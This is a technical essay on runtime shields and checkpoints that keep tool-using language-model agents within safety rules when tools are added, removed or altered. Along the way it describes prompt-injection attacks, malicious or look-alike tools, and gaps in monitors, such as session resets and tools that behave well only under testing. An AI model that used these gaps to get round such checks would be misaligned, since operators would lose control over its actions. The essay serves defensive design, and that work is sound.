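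An operator who is unsure what a new tool can do should list more outcomes rather than fewer, because an omitted outcome voids the guarantee, while a superfluous one only makes the shield stricter. In an experiment, Baheri and Wei built several shields from 4,000 logged episodes of a careful agent that never did anything harmful. One shield treated the logged frequencies as exact, so it gave unseen harms a probability of zero. It certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversarial controller then did harm in every trial. Baheri and Wei's own shield, which allowed for outcomes missing from the logs, blocked 4.2 per cent of state-action combinations, and the same adversary did no harm.

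### Misleading descriptions

A misleading tool description can sway the language model that picks the calls, but it cannot break the guarantee, which holds however the model chooses among the allowed actions. Baheri and Wei tested an attack that planted an instruction in a file rather than a tool description, but the proof does not depend on where the misleading text appears. Without the shield, the attack succeeded against their largest model in 31 of the 39 episodes that contained it. With the shield, the model still attempted the deletions, but the shield blocked all of them, and the model completed its real task in 55.3 per cent of episodes, the same rate as without the shield.

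The guarantee fails if a misleading description sways whoever fills in T(s, b). Suppose a tool called `backup_notes` is described as saving a copy of the agent's notes but actually uploads them to an outside server. An engineer who relies on the description will record that calling the tool leaves a tainted agent tainted and breaks no rule. The admission test then lets the agent call the tool after reading customer records. Having a second language model fill in T(s, b) doesn't solve the problem, because the same description can mislead that model too.

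In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 17,030 tools from Python servers. It flagged 1,907 of them, or 11.2 per cent, as inconsistent. About a quarter of these had undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. The paper gives the example of a weather tool that also stores the user's queries and reports them to an analytics service. The most common fault, in 35.4 per cent of cases, was a description that overstated what the code did. Such a tool is usually a nuisance, but it can defeat a shield if the missing function is the one that closes a link.

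The true share may be somewhat higher. Shi and colleagues checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. At those rates, about 2,200 tools in the whole set, or 13 per cent, would have a mismatch. Most mismatches probably come from careless documentation rather than malice, but a shield built on a wrong entry fails whatever the cause.

Text from a server can also mislead a running shield. Anand and colleagues use a language model to turn tool results written in ordinary language into labels, and their shield tracks the agent's state using those labels. They acknowledge that the model adds variability. In their tests, open-weights models did the labelling poorly unless they were fine-tuned, while a small commercial model did it well enough.

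A server's annotations are no safer than its descriptions as a basis for T. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete files anyway. To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, it recommends network controls or sandboxing. If a tool runs in a sandbox with no network access, the operator can leave "data sent outside" off the tool's list of outcomes in T, whatever the description claims.

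### A shield that survives any arrival or departure

An operator who expects tools to come and go could compute a shield for every possible tool set, but ten unreliable tools already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. *Graph-Based Controller Synthesis for Safety-Constrained, Resilient Systems* (2018) describes a similar problem for machines that lose control of some of their parts. Each candidate design is a different safety game, and searching all of them takes too much computation.

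A single shield is enough if its region depends only on tools that will not be removed. Let C be the set of core tools, which the operator controls; all other tools are plug-ins. The operator computes the region W(C) from the core tools alone. In state s, the shield allows any available tool a, core or plug-in, exactly when T(s, a) ⊆ W(C).

This shield is safe and non-blocking no matter how plug-in tools are added or removed, as long as the agent starts in W(C). Every allowed call leads to a state in W(C), which contains only safe states. Every state in W(C) also has a core tool that keeps the agent there, so the agent never runs out of allowed calls. Because W(C) doesn't depend on plug-in tools, the operator can keep the same shield when one is removed, even in the middle of a task. A new plug-in tool only needs the one-step test.

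If the environment may withdraw any plug-in tools before each move, a shield that must stay safe after every withdrawal can allow only calls whose outcomes all lie in W(C). The environment can withdraw all the plug-ins permanently, and then the agent can keep the rules only from states in W(C). Allowing a call with an outcome outside W(C) could therefore lead the agent into a state where the environment can force a violation.

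A plug-in tool can disappear after the shield allows a call but before the server carries it out, so the outcomes in T(s, b) should include the call failing and using up a step. The construction does not protect against an altered tool, because T(s, b) then describes the tool's old code.

How much the construction restricts the agent depends on which tools are core. If `close_link` is the only plug-in tool, W(C) consists of the two states without an open link. The shield then allows 7 of the 30 combinations of state and call, compared with 20 when all five tools are dependable. It never allows `open_link`, even when `close_link` is working, so an agent whose job includes sharing brochures would be of little use.

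The result is very different if `close_link` is the only core tool. From each of the six safe states it leads to a state without an open link, so W({`close_link`}) contains all six. The other tools can come from outside servers. When they are all available, the shield allows the full 20 combinations. The operator could supply the core tool as a short script that sends the storage provider a request to close the link, but the script has to work every time. If the provider can time out, an accurate model must include that outcome, and the region shrinks back to two states.

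## Blocking unknown tools, and treating changed tools as unknown

The old shield stays valid if the operator blocks a newly added tool in every state, as the previous section showed. To do this without watching every server, the operator needs software that blocks any tool not explicitly allowed, a rule called default-deny. The same rule can cover changed tools if the software detects the change and treats the new version as an unknown tool.

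### One checkpoint for every call

A default-deny system sends every tool call through one checkpoint, which keeps a list of admitted tools. If a call names an admitted tool, the checkpoint passes it to the shield, which decides whether the call is safe in the current state. For any other tool, the checkpoint can return an error, hide the tool so the model never proposes it, or hold the call until a person decides. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that runs tool-using agents and similarly sorts their calls into allow, prompt and deny.

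The checkpoint works only if the agent cannot reach the tools by another route. *Mandato* (2026) describes a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and the tool servers. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were the tool server, and the real servers accept connections only from the proxy, which proves its identity cryptographically. The proxy also fails closed, meaning that a fault in it stops calls. But a proxy can check only the calls that leave the agent's software. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a rule system that can run as a proxy, and note that in this form it cannot protect tools built into the agent. An operator who relies on a proxy therefore has to disable those tools or add a second checkpoint inside the agent.

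Mandato parks a call that is waiting for a person's decision, so a slow reply doesn't tie up the connection. For the office agent, a parked call doesn't use up a step, but if Rule 2 set its deadline in minutes, the wait could break the rule.

### Hiding a tool or refusing the call

A checkpoint can act when the client fetches the tool list or when the model calls a tool. The proxy Uppala (2026) built in *Prompts Don't Protect* does both. Each tool in its registry has labels such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent presents a signed token containing its role. A policy file lists the labels each role may use. When an agent asks for its tools, the proxy returns only those its role permits. It checks again at each call, because the model may invent a tool name or copy one from a malicious document.

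Uppala tested three language models, with a registry of 507 tools, on 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using a forbidden tool. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The models either saw the forbidden tools with no guidance, saw them with a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, or saw only the tools that the proxy let through. A separate test used 140 ordinary requests that the agent's permitted tools could satisfy.

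| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no guidance | Forbidden tool chosen, list in prompt | Forbidden tool chosen, proxy | Ordinary requests met, list in prompt | Ordinary requests met, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a model cannot select a tool that is missing from the list it chooses from. The prompt results are more informative, since none of the three models reliably obeyed a written list.

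The proxy denied no permitted call, but Qwen's success rate on ordinary requests was 12 percentage points lower with it than with the prompt, and Llama's was slightly higher. Uppala also gave the models 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. Behind the proxy, Llama called some tool in 71 of them and Qwen in 14. A weak model that can't see the right tool may therefore use a wrong one. A shield keeps such calls within the rules, but the user still gets a poor result.

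The delay is small. Uppala's proxy took a median of 1.523 milliseconds to produce a filtered list, most of it spent on a database lookup, and the client waited a median of 2.781 milliseconds in all. Both figures come from one machine with no real network, but a language model typically takes at least half a second to respond. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) measured a plain access list, which added between 0.03 and 0.10 milliseconds to a workflow that took 2.28 milliseconds.

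A shield that filters the tool list still has to check each call, because whether it allows `send_external` can change in the middle of a task, and the client may not fetch the list again when it does. Filtering suits tools that the shield would block in every state, including every tool without an entry in its table. It also keeps their descriptions out of the model's context, where a malicious description could influence how the model uses other tools. For a tool that the shield blocks only in some states, refusing the call works better because the refusal can explain the problem. Progent returns the reason for a refusal and asks the model to try other tools or arguments.

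### Rules about arguments and sequences

Progent's rules name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule can let an agent post to Slack only if the recipient is `alice`. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text, and proposes changes as the task unfolds. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks whether the new policy P′ allows only calls that the old one allowed:

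A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent applies a change automatically if the solver finds that it narrows the agent's permissions. Otherwise the change needs approval. A malicious document may cause the language model to propose wider permissions, but it can't make the solver classify them as narrower.

Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material such as emails and web pages. Attacks succeeded in 39.9 per cent of cases without Progent and 1.0 per cent with it, and the agent completed about as many of its own tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

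Shi, He and colleagues regard narrowing as safe because it only removes permissions. Narrowing is safe for Rule 1, which forbids an action, but not for Rule 2, which requires one. If a policy change removes `close_link` while a link is open, the agent can no longer follow Rule 2. Progent guarantees that permissions do not grow without approval but, unlike a shield, does not guarantee that the agent always has a permitted call.

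Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar checkpoint in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS made the policy feature generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Operators write rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, and attach them to a gateway that carries all the agent's tool calls. Once an operator has attached a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits.

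Cedar rules apply to each call separately. In August 2026, Amazon added temporal policies, which can also depend on earlier calls in the same session. The gateway still allows a request only if a rule permits it and no rule forbids it, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example in which an agent may transfer money only to an account it looked up within the past hour. Another rule forbids any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more, so the gateway allows two transfers of 1,000 and blocks the third.

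An operator could write Rule 1 in this language by forbidding `send_external` after a `read_records` call. The documentation suggests having the rule look for the request to read the records, which the gateway logs when it authorizes the call. The gateway logs the response shortly after the call finishes, so a fast agent might send a message before the log shows that it has read the records. AWS also warns that a caller can reset a session's limits by starting a new session, because the caller supplies the session number. An agent able to do this would appear clean again while still holding the customer records.

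Rule 2 shows how such policies differ from a shield. An operator could reproduce that row of the shield's table by forbidding every call except `close_link` when the agent has one call left. But the policy looks only at past events and the current request, so if the server withdrew `close_link`, the gateway would still let the agent open a link that it could not close. A shield recomputed without `close_link` blocks `open_link` from the start.

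InfoQ (2026) reports two further drawbacks that Amazon acknowledges. Evaluating a temporal rule can take longer as the log grows, and Cedar's tools for formally analyzing a set of policies do not work on temporal conditions.

### What blocking costs

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, measured how stricter checking affects completed work. Without using a language model, they replayed scripted sequences of tool calls through a permission layer that can allow a call, deny it, ask for approval or alter it. They turned 20 per cent of eligible calls into misuse, such as reaching files outside the workspace, and simulated faults such as time-outs. Each level of strictness in the table also includes the checks from the levels above it.

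| Level of checking | Misuse blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Argument formats | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Lists of allowed and denied tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Limits on arguments and budgets | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Approvals and removal of secrets | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

With 45 runs at each level, completed tasks fell from 16 to 3. This probably overstates the loss for a real agent, because a replayed script can't try another approach after a refusal. Progent's agents received an explanation and could adapt, and they kept most of their success rate. Progent also tailors its rules to each task, whereas Sigdel and Baral applied general ones.

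Lists of tool names blocked none of the misuse, which was mostly bad arguments to ordinary tools. Checking argument formats also blocked none, even though the misuse included wrong types and out-of-range values. This is hard to explain and is a reason to treat the figures with caution.

Default-deny also takes up people's attention, and an operator who receives too many requests may start approving them without reading. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of policy changes needed approval. Shi, He and colleagues imitated a careless user by approving every change, and 1.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every proposed expansion, no attacks succeeded. Carelessness made little difference because the first policy alone had cut successful attacks to 2.5 per cent. The tests did not measure how well people judge such requests after months of answering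 them.

### Allowing low-risk tools by default

An operator can reduce requests by allowing low-risk tools without asking. In the AgentDojo tests, Progent always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools, since agents need them to plan their work. If people see fewer trivial requests, they may examine the serious ones more carefully.

A shield can handle this safely by giving each low-risk tool the same table entries as `wait`. The tool then changes nothing the rules track, but the shield still blocks it when the agent has only one call left to close a link.

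The difficulty is deciding which tools are low-risk. Even a read-only tool may not be. For example, `read_records` alters no data, but it taints the agent. Any call to an outside server also sends its arguments there. If a tainted agent looks up a customer's name with an outside search tool, it sends confidential data outside the company, even though the search is read-only. Such a tool can share `wait`'s entries only while the agent is clean.

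A server's annotations can't establish whether its tools are safe, so the safest tools to allow by default are those the operator runs in a sandbox with no access to the network or confidential files.

### What a list of names misses

An admitted tool can allow actions that the list doesn't name. A shell, for example, runs whatever command the agent writes, so its entry in the model must include everything any command could do. If the shell has network access, a tainted agent could use it to send out customer records, so the shield has to block the shell entirely in tainted states. If the operator assumes that the agent will only run build scripts, the proof applies only to a shell limited to those scripts.

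Sigdel and Baral's sample policy forbids shell commands that match dangerous patterns, such as one for deleting a whole directory tree. But a program can delete the same files in many other ways, so blocking that pattern does not rule out deletion, whereas restricting the shell's file and network access from outside does.

A dispatcher is a tool that takes another tool's name as an argument and calls that tool. The checkpoint sees the same admitted name whichever tool runs. The server can add tools behind the dispatcher without changing the list that the client fetches. Dispatchers may become more common now that the Model Context Protocol no longer lets a discovery tool add to the server's list. If the operator has a complete list of the tools behind a dispatcher, the checkpoint can read the inner name and treat each tool as a separate action. Otherwise the safe choice is to block the dispatcher.

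Both cases require the checkpoint to inspect arguments. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of three agent frameworks. All three control which tools they expose, but none checks the argument values of each call by default.

A name list also does not detect changes in a tool's behavior. If a developer rewrites `close_link` but keeps the name, the checkpoint still allows it.

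### Identifying a tool by its definition

A checkpoint can identify a tool by its server, its name and its definition hash. The hash is a short fingerprint of the tool's name, description and input format, and in practice it changes whenever any of them does. The checkpoint stores the hash when the operator admits the tool and recomputes it each time the client fetches the tool list. If the hashes differ, the checkpoint treats the tool as unknown. It should identify the server by its web address or the command that starts it, because each server sets its own name.

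Few products treat a changed tool as unknown. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight clients and scanners for the Model Context Protocol in September 2026 to see how they respond when an approved tool starts accepting more inputs. It could determine the behavior of six, and none of these asked the user to approve the tool again. The code editor VS Code ties approvals to the tool's name. The scanner `mcp-scan` hashed only the description, so it missed changes to the input format.

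One reason not to ask the user is the number of approval requests. Ameur and colleagues compared successive versions of 39 server packages, using 604 releases published between January 2025 and September 2026. They counted how many times different rules would require a user to approve an existing tool again, and how many times each rule would accept, without telling the user, a tool that had begun to take new inputs while its old calls still worked.

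| When the rule asks again | Questions | New inputs accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to the input format | 1,197 | 0 |
| The input format may allow something new (*SchemaCaps*) | 645 | 0 |
| Old calls might stop working | 617 | 412 |

Under each rule, the client would also ask about the 907 tools that servers added. Asking about every change meant about one question for every three updates of the protocol's official servers, but about eight per update for the third-party servers. A client could ask once per update instead of once per tool, though the user would have more to read each time. Ameur and colleagues counted questions and did not study how people answer them, but they believe that even 645 questions would encourage automatic approval.

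Treating a changed tool as unknown is meant to catch changes like one in Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands. In version 0.1.35, its `execute_command` tool gained an argument for choosing which shell runs the command. All old calls still worked, but a safety rule written for commands in one shell might not cover commands in another.

This rule can miss changes that matter to a shield. It raises no question when a tool's only change is to accept fewer inputs, since the agent gains no new power. But if `close_link` stops accepting some links, the agent may be unable to keep Rule 2. The looser rule also ignores description changes, which caused 807 of the 2,004 questions. Most of these changes are probably harmless, but an edited description may be the only visible sign that the code has changed too. An operator could reasonably check the full hash for tools that can break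 a rule or are needed to keep one, and use the looser rule for the rest.

Blocking a changed tool has the same effect as removing it, so the checkpoint can cause a violation. Suppose a link is open with one call left to close it, and the developer of `close_link` corrects a spelling mistake in the tool's description. The hash changes, the checkpoint blocks the tool, and every call the agent can still make breaks Rule 2. Allowing the call to `close_link` would probably have closed the link.

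The shield built on core tools avoids this problem because the agent always has an allowed call, no matter how many plug-in tools the checkpoint blocks. The hash check adds some of the protection against altered tools that this shield lacked. It treats a detected alteration as a removal followed by an addition, both of which the shield can handle. This argument combines the proofs in the previous section and does not come from a published paper. The operator should update core tools only between tasks, when no link is open.

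The server may still change a tool between the hash check and the call. Fetching the tool list again just before a risky call shortens this interval but doesn't eliminate it.

### Signed definitions

A hash shows that a definition has changed but not who wrote it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that providers cryptographically sign their tool definitions. They describe an attacker who copies the name, description and input format of a trusted company's tool, "SecureDocs Scanner". The client then has two identical entries, and the user may choose the one that steals documents. With signatures, the client can check each definition against the company's public key and hide or block the forgery.

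In ETDI, the client first checks the signature and then compares the tool's definition with the version the user approved. It asks for approval if the tool is new, if the version number is higher, or if the content has changed under the same version number. If a server offers an older version than the approved one, the client follows the operator's policy.

ETDI also requires providers to issue a new signed version whenever a tool's functionality changes. To make this easier to check, a definition can include a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool. However, a dishonest provider can change the code without changing the definition or that description. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider later makes it upload financial documents while keeping the same version number. If the provider did not change the signed definition, the signature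 would still be valid and would identify who is responsible, but it would not prevent the upload.

### Testing what a tool does

A tool's code can change while its definition stays the same, so the checkpoint can also test the tool. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records how a trusted copy of each tool responds to up to 512 valid inputs, called probes. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID sends it some of these probes and compares its responses with the recorded ones, ignoring details expected to vary, such as timestamps. Choosing the probes secretly at random makes it harder for a malicious tool to behave well only when tested.

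ProbeID scores the difference between each pair of responses from 0 (identical) to 1 and averages the scores. It refuses the tool if the average exceeds s + ε, where s is the average difference between two runs of the trusted copy and

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

Here m is the number of probes and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512. If a replacement's true average exceeds s + 2ε, ProbeID rejects it with at least 95 per cent probability. Suppose a tool always gives the same response to the same input, so s = 0. If a new version gives a completely different response to one input in twenty, its average is 0.05, which is below the threshold even with 512 probes. Chen and colleagues found that ProbeID accepted such replacements for 14 of 22 tools that they ran locally.

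They then tested an agent on 16 tasks using four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. In half the conditions, they replaced the servers with altered versions that had identical definitions but gave some wrong answers. After each run, they repeated the agent's calls on the original servers to see which answers were wrong.

| Servers | ProbeID | Calls compared | Wrong answers | Tasks affected | Calls refused |
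|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | off | 1,388 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Original | on | 1,347 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered | off | 1,476 | 93 (6.3%) | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered | on | 1,159 | 20 (1.7%) | 9 of 16 | 102 |

The benchmark is a poor measure of how much the refusals hindered the agent. It scored every task as completed in all four conditions, including the 15 tasks in which the agent had received wrong answers. In one task, ProbeID refused all seven of the agent's calls to the altered server, and the benchmark still counted the task as a success.

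All 20 remaining wrong answers came from two tools whose probes never reached the altered behavior. One calculates the determinant of a stored matrix. Its probes referred to matrices that did not exist, so the original and altered versions returned the same error, and more probes of the same kind would not have revealed the change.

Testing also uses many calls. With the original servers, ProbeID made 135,111 probe calls while the agent made 1,417 calls, or about 95 probes per agent call. Chen and colleagues later tried a simpler test that counts any difference between two responses as a full mismatch. With at most 32 probes per check, it made 8,412 probe calls on the altered servers and left 22 wrong answers in 8 tasks. They chose this setting after seeing earlier results, so it may work less well on other tools.

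Harmless changes can trigger refusals too. Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks. Seven changed their responses without changing version number. Three of these were weather tools reporting new conditions. Another three changed their error messages after a reinstallation, which they attribute to a different version of a supporting library. They found no sign of malice in any of the seven tools. With 32 probes, the simpler test would have refused three of the seven.

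Probing is also difficult because a probe is a real call. Probing `open_link` would publish a folder, so the operator has to test it on a separate copy that can be reset. Chen and colleagues show why resetting matters with a tool that adds to a running total at every call. When they reused the same copy, even the trusted tool failed to match its own earlier responses. It always matched when each test used a fresh copy. The developer of a remote tool may not offer a test copy.

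Finally, ProbeID compares only what a tool returns. Suppose a new version of `close_link` closes the link, returns the usual confirmation and also uploads the folder's contents to an outside server. It would pass every probe, however many the operator used. To find the upload, the operator would have to inspect the tool's code or monitor its network traffic.

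## Shields written over kinds of effect instead of tool names

A new tool stays blocked until someone works out what it can do in every state of the shield's model. The rules may need rewriting too, since Rule 1 names only `send_external`. An operator can avoid most of this work by writing the rules and the shield's table in terms of a short, fixed list of kinds of effect. Each tool then gets an effect label listing the kinds of effect it may have, and the shield looks up that label instead of the tool's name. Such a shield is called parametric. The operator computes it once and supplies each new tool's label as a parameter.

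The construction below extends the earlier proofs and does not come from a published paper.

### A table with a column for each label

The office agent's two rules need four effects:

- `read`: the call brings confidential data into the agent's context.
- `send`: the call passes data to someone outside the company.
- `open`: the call creates a public link.
- `close`: the call shuts the link.

Each name now stands for "the current call has this effect", and the rules become:

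G(`read` → G ¬`send`)

G(`open` → X(`close` ∨ X `close`))

`read_records` has the label {`read`}, `send_external` has the label {`send`}, and `wait` has an empty label. Rule 1 now covers every tool whose label contains `send`, whatever its name.

Four effects give 2⁴ = 16 possible labels. Before any plug-in tool arrives, the operator computes a table with a row for each state and a column for each label. Admitting a tool then means deciding its label and storing one entry that pairs the label with the tool's definition hash.

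The winning region W is computed from the core tools alone, so plug-in tools can be added or removed without changing W. Below, `close_link` and `wait` are core tools that always work, and W contains all six safe states.

### What a single call can do

A label lists a tool's possible effects but not their order. One call might send three messages, read a file and then send a fourth, or it might fail and do nothing. The model therefore has to include every state that the agent could reach from s through any sequence of the labelled effects, including sequences with repeats and the empty sequence. The call counter advances only once, at the end of the sequence. The resulting set of states is T_L(s), where L is the label, and the shield allows the tool in state s exactly when T_L(s) ⊆ W. Since there are finitely many states, a simple search can compute T_L(s).

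Pooling the separate outcomes of each effect is easier but unsafe. Suppose a tool called `export_report` reads customer records and emails them to an outside accountant in one call, so its label is {`read`, `send`}. If the agent is clean and has no open link, `read` alone leads to "tainted, no link", and `send` alone leaves the agent clean. Both states are in W, so a shield that pooled them would allow the call, and the records would leave the company. In the model with sequences, `read` followed by `send` leads to the violation state, and the shield blocks the tool in all six states.

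The counter has to advance exactly once per call. If every effect used up a call, a tool labelled {`send`} could use up two calls by sending two messages at once, so the shield would block it whenever a link was open. If the counter never advanced, the shield would allow a tool with an empty label when the agent had one call left, and the agent would miss its deadline. (For the count to match the original model, `open` sets the counter to three, and the advance at the end of the call leaves two.)

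### When a label is sound

The label must include every effect the tool really has. If E(b) is the set of effects that tool b can really have and L(b) is its label, the condition is

E(b) ⊆ L(b).

To see why this is enough, suppose the agent is in a state s in W and the shield allows b. The call produces a sequence of effects from E(b), all of which are also in L(b), so the resulting state is in T_L(b)(s). The shield allows b only if that whole set lies in W, so the agent is still in W after the call, and safety follows by induction as before. The shield is also non-blocking, because the core tools always leave the agent an allowed call.

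A label that is too long, like a superfluous outcome in T, only makes the shield stricter.

A label that omits an effect can void the guarantee for other tools too. Suppose `summarise_inbox` has an empty label, but some of the messages it reads contain customer records. Calling it breaks no rule, but the shield's state still shows that the agent hasn't read any customer records. The shield then allows a call to `send_external`, whose label is correct, and the agent sends the records out.

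The shield also has to know which outcome occurred. A tool labelled {`read`} may or may not have returned confidential data. If the shield can't tell from the reply, it can keep a set of states the agent might be in and allow a call only if all of them allow it. The office agent never gets stuck this way, because all six states allow `close_link`. In another model, the operator might have to run the computation over sets of states, and even six states have 63 non-empty subsets.

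The proof also assumes that calls happen one at a time. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 in parallel. Each booking fits the budget, but the two together exceed it. Similarly, an office agent that must close a link within its next two calls could issue two harmless calls at once. Each would pass the shield's check, but together they would use up both calls and leave the link open. The checkpoint should release one call, update the state, and only then check the next.

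### Tools the agent depends on

A label lists the effects a tool may have, so the shield cannot assume that a call will have them. Suppose a server offers `revoke_link` with the label {`close`}. A call may leave the link open, so with one call left the shield blocks `revoke_link` and allows only the core tool `close_link`.

A labelled tool can never enlarge the winning region, because its outcomes always include those of `wait`. So given the labels, the operator would gain nothing by recomputing the region each time a tool arrived.

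To count `revoke_link` as a way of closing links, the operator needs a second kind of label that lists effects the tool always has. Unlike with the first kind, leaving out a real effect is harmless, but including one that sometimes fails is dangerous. Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which an agent's effects on the outside world can go wrong. In one that is close to this case, the agent's software gets no confirmation of a call, assumes that it succeeded, and finishes the task without a required effect. They conclude that a tool must offer an authoritative way to find out what happened, such as a status query. An operator would need at least such a check to rely on `revoke_link`.

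### The example of `post_webhook`

Suppose a server adds a tool called `post_webhook`, which posts text to a webhook outside the company. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when data arrives there. The table shows what the shield does with the tool under three labels.

| State | No effect | {`send`} | Every effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no link | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Clean, two calls left | allowed | allowed | blocked |
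| Clean, one call left | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Tainted, no link | allowed (leak) | blocked | blocked |
| Tainted, two calls left | allowed (leak) | blocked | blocked |
| Tainted, one call left | blocked | blocked | blocked |

With the label {`send`}, the shield treats `post_webhook` exactly like `send_external`. With an empty label, it treats the tool like `wait`, so a tainted agent can post customer records to the webhook. The shield raises no alarm because, in its model, nothing has left the company.

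With the full label, the shield blocks the tool everywhere, because `read` followed by `send` breaks Rule 1 from any state. Giving every unknown tool the full label is therefore the same as default-deny, but only when Rule 1 is in force. If the operator had Rule 2 alone, the full label would still allow an unknown tool whenever the agent had no open link or had two calls left. Default-deny would block it, which is wiser for a tool nobody has examined, since it may have effects that are not on the list.

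Each of the 16 labels behaves like one of these three. The eight without `send` match the first column, the four with `send` but not `read` match the second, and the four with both match the third. A mistake about `open` therefore doesn't change whether the shield allows `post_webhook`, but it does change what the shield requires afterwards. If the webhook starts a program that shares a folder publicly, the label also needs `open`, so that after each call the shield assumes a link may be open and makes the agent close it in time.

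### When the operator has to recompute

The method fails for a tool whose effect is not in the vocabulary. The earlier example, `schedule_send`, is such a tool because `send` describes only sending during the call. The operator can either block the tool or add an effect for queuing a message, along with the fact "a message is pending", and recompute the shield.

Adding an effect also means reviewing the labels of all the existing tools, because nobody has checked whether they can queue messages. Until the review is complete, the operator has to assume they can.

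A new rule may need a new state variable even if it needs no new effect. Suppose the operator adds the reverse of Rule 1, so that the agent may not read confidential records after sending anything outside. The shield must now track whether the agent has sent anything outside. The number of safe states increases from six to nine, and the operator has to recompute the table, but every label remains valid.

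Rules that limit a count are harder to enforce with effect labels. Under "send at most three messages per task", the shield would block every tool labelled {`send`} from the start, because a label is a set of effects and doesn't limit how many messages one call can send. The operator would have to define a finer effect, such as "sends exactly one message", and relabel the tools.

Labels also ignore a call's arguments unless the operator splits the tool into several call types, and many business rules depend on arguments. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, analysed the requirements in three benchmarks for specialised agents, such as one that handles airline bookings. They judged that software could strictly enforce 74 per cent of the requirements. Of those, 95 per cent needed only simple checks, mostly of the calls themselves, such as checking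 that an agent doesn't cancel a flight that has already flown. The other 5 per cent, about 4 per cent of all the requirements, needed heavier methods such as tracking where data flows or the order of calls. Effect labels may matter more for an agent with plug-in tools, because the benchmark agents have fixed tools that their designers chose for the job.

### The hints that tools carry today

The Model Context Protocol already has a small vocabulary of this kind. A tool's annotations can include four yes-or-no hints. The current revision's schema, as Model Context Protocol publishes it in its Python kit, gives them these meanings and defaults:

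| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite things as well as add them | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | true |

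The defaults, like a sound label, err toward overstating what a tool can do. A client should assume that a tool without annotations can change or destroy things and reach the outside world.

However, the hints don't fit the office agent's rules well. If `readOnlyHint` is true, the operator can leave `open` and `close` off the label. If `openWorldHint` is false, the operator can perhaps leave off `send`, although Model Context Protocol notes that "external" may mean outside the company's network or only outside the local machine. No hint covers reading confidential data, so an operator who relied on hints alone would have to put `read` on every label. The shield would then always block any tool that might reach outside, including an honestly annotated `send_external`, because its label would have both `read` and `send`.

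Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools from the remote servers they could reach in the official registry. They found that the annotation fields were widely used but too coarse to fully express any of the capabilities on their list, such as confirming whether an effect occurred.

Annotations were much less common in other counts. Of the 2,766 tools that Afsar collected, 58.8 per cent had none. Annotation varied by server, with 72 servers annotating every tool and 122 annotating none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5 per cent. The samples probably explain much of the difference, since Afsar's servers ran locally and Trofimov and Novikov's were remote.

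The larger problem is that annotations can come from servers the client doesn't trust. In the current revision, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) still requires clients to distrust these annotations, and the schema adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on them. An operator can use hints from an untrusted server to add to a tool's label but not to remove anything from it. Believing such a server when it marks a tool as destructive does little harm, but believing it when it marks a tool as read-only could void the guarantee.

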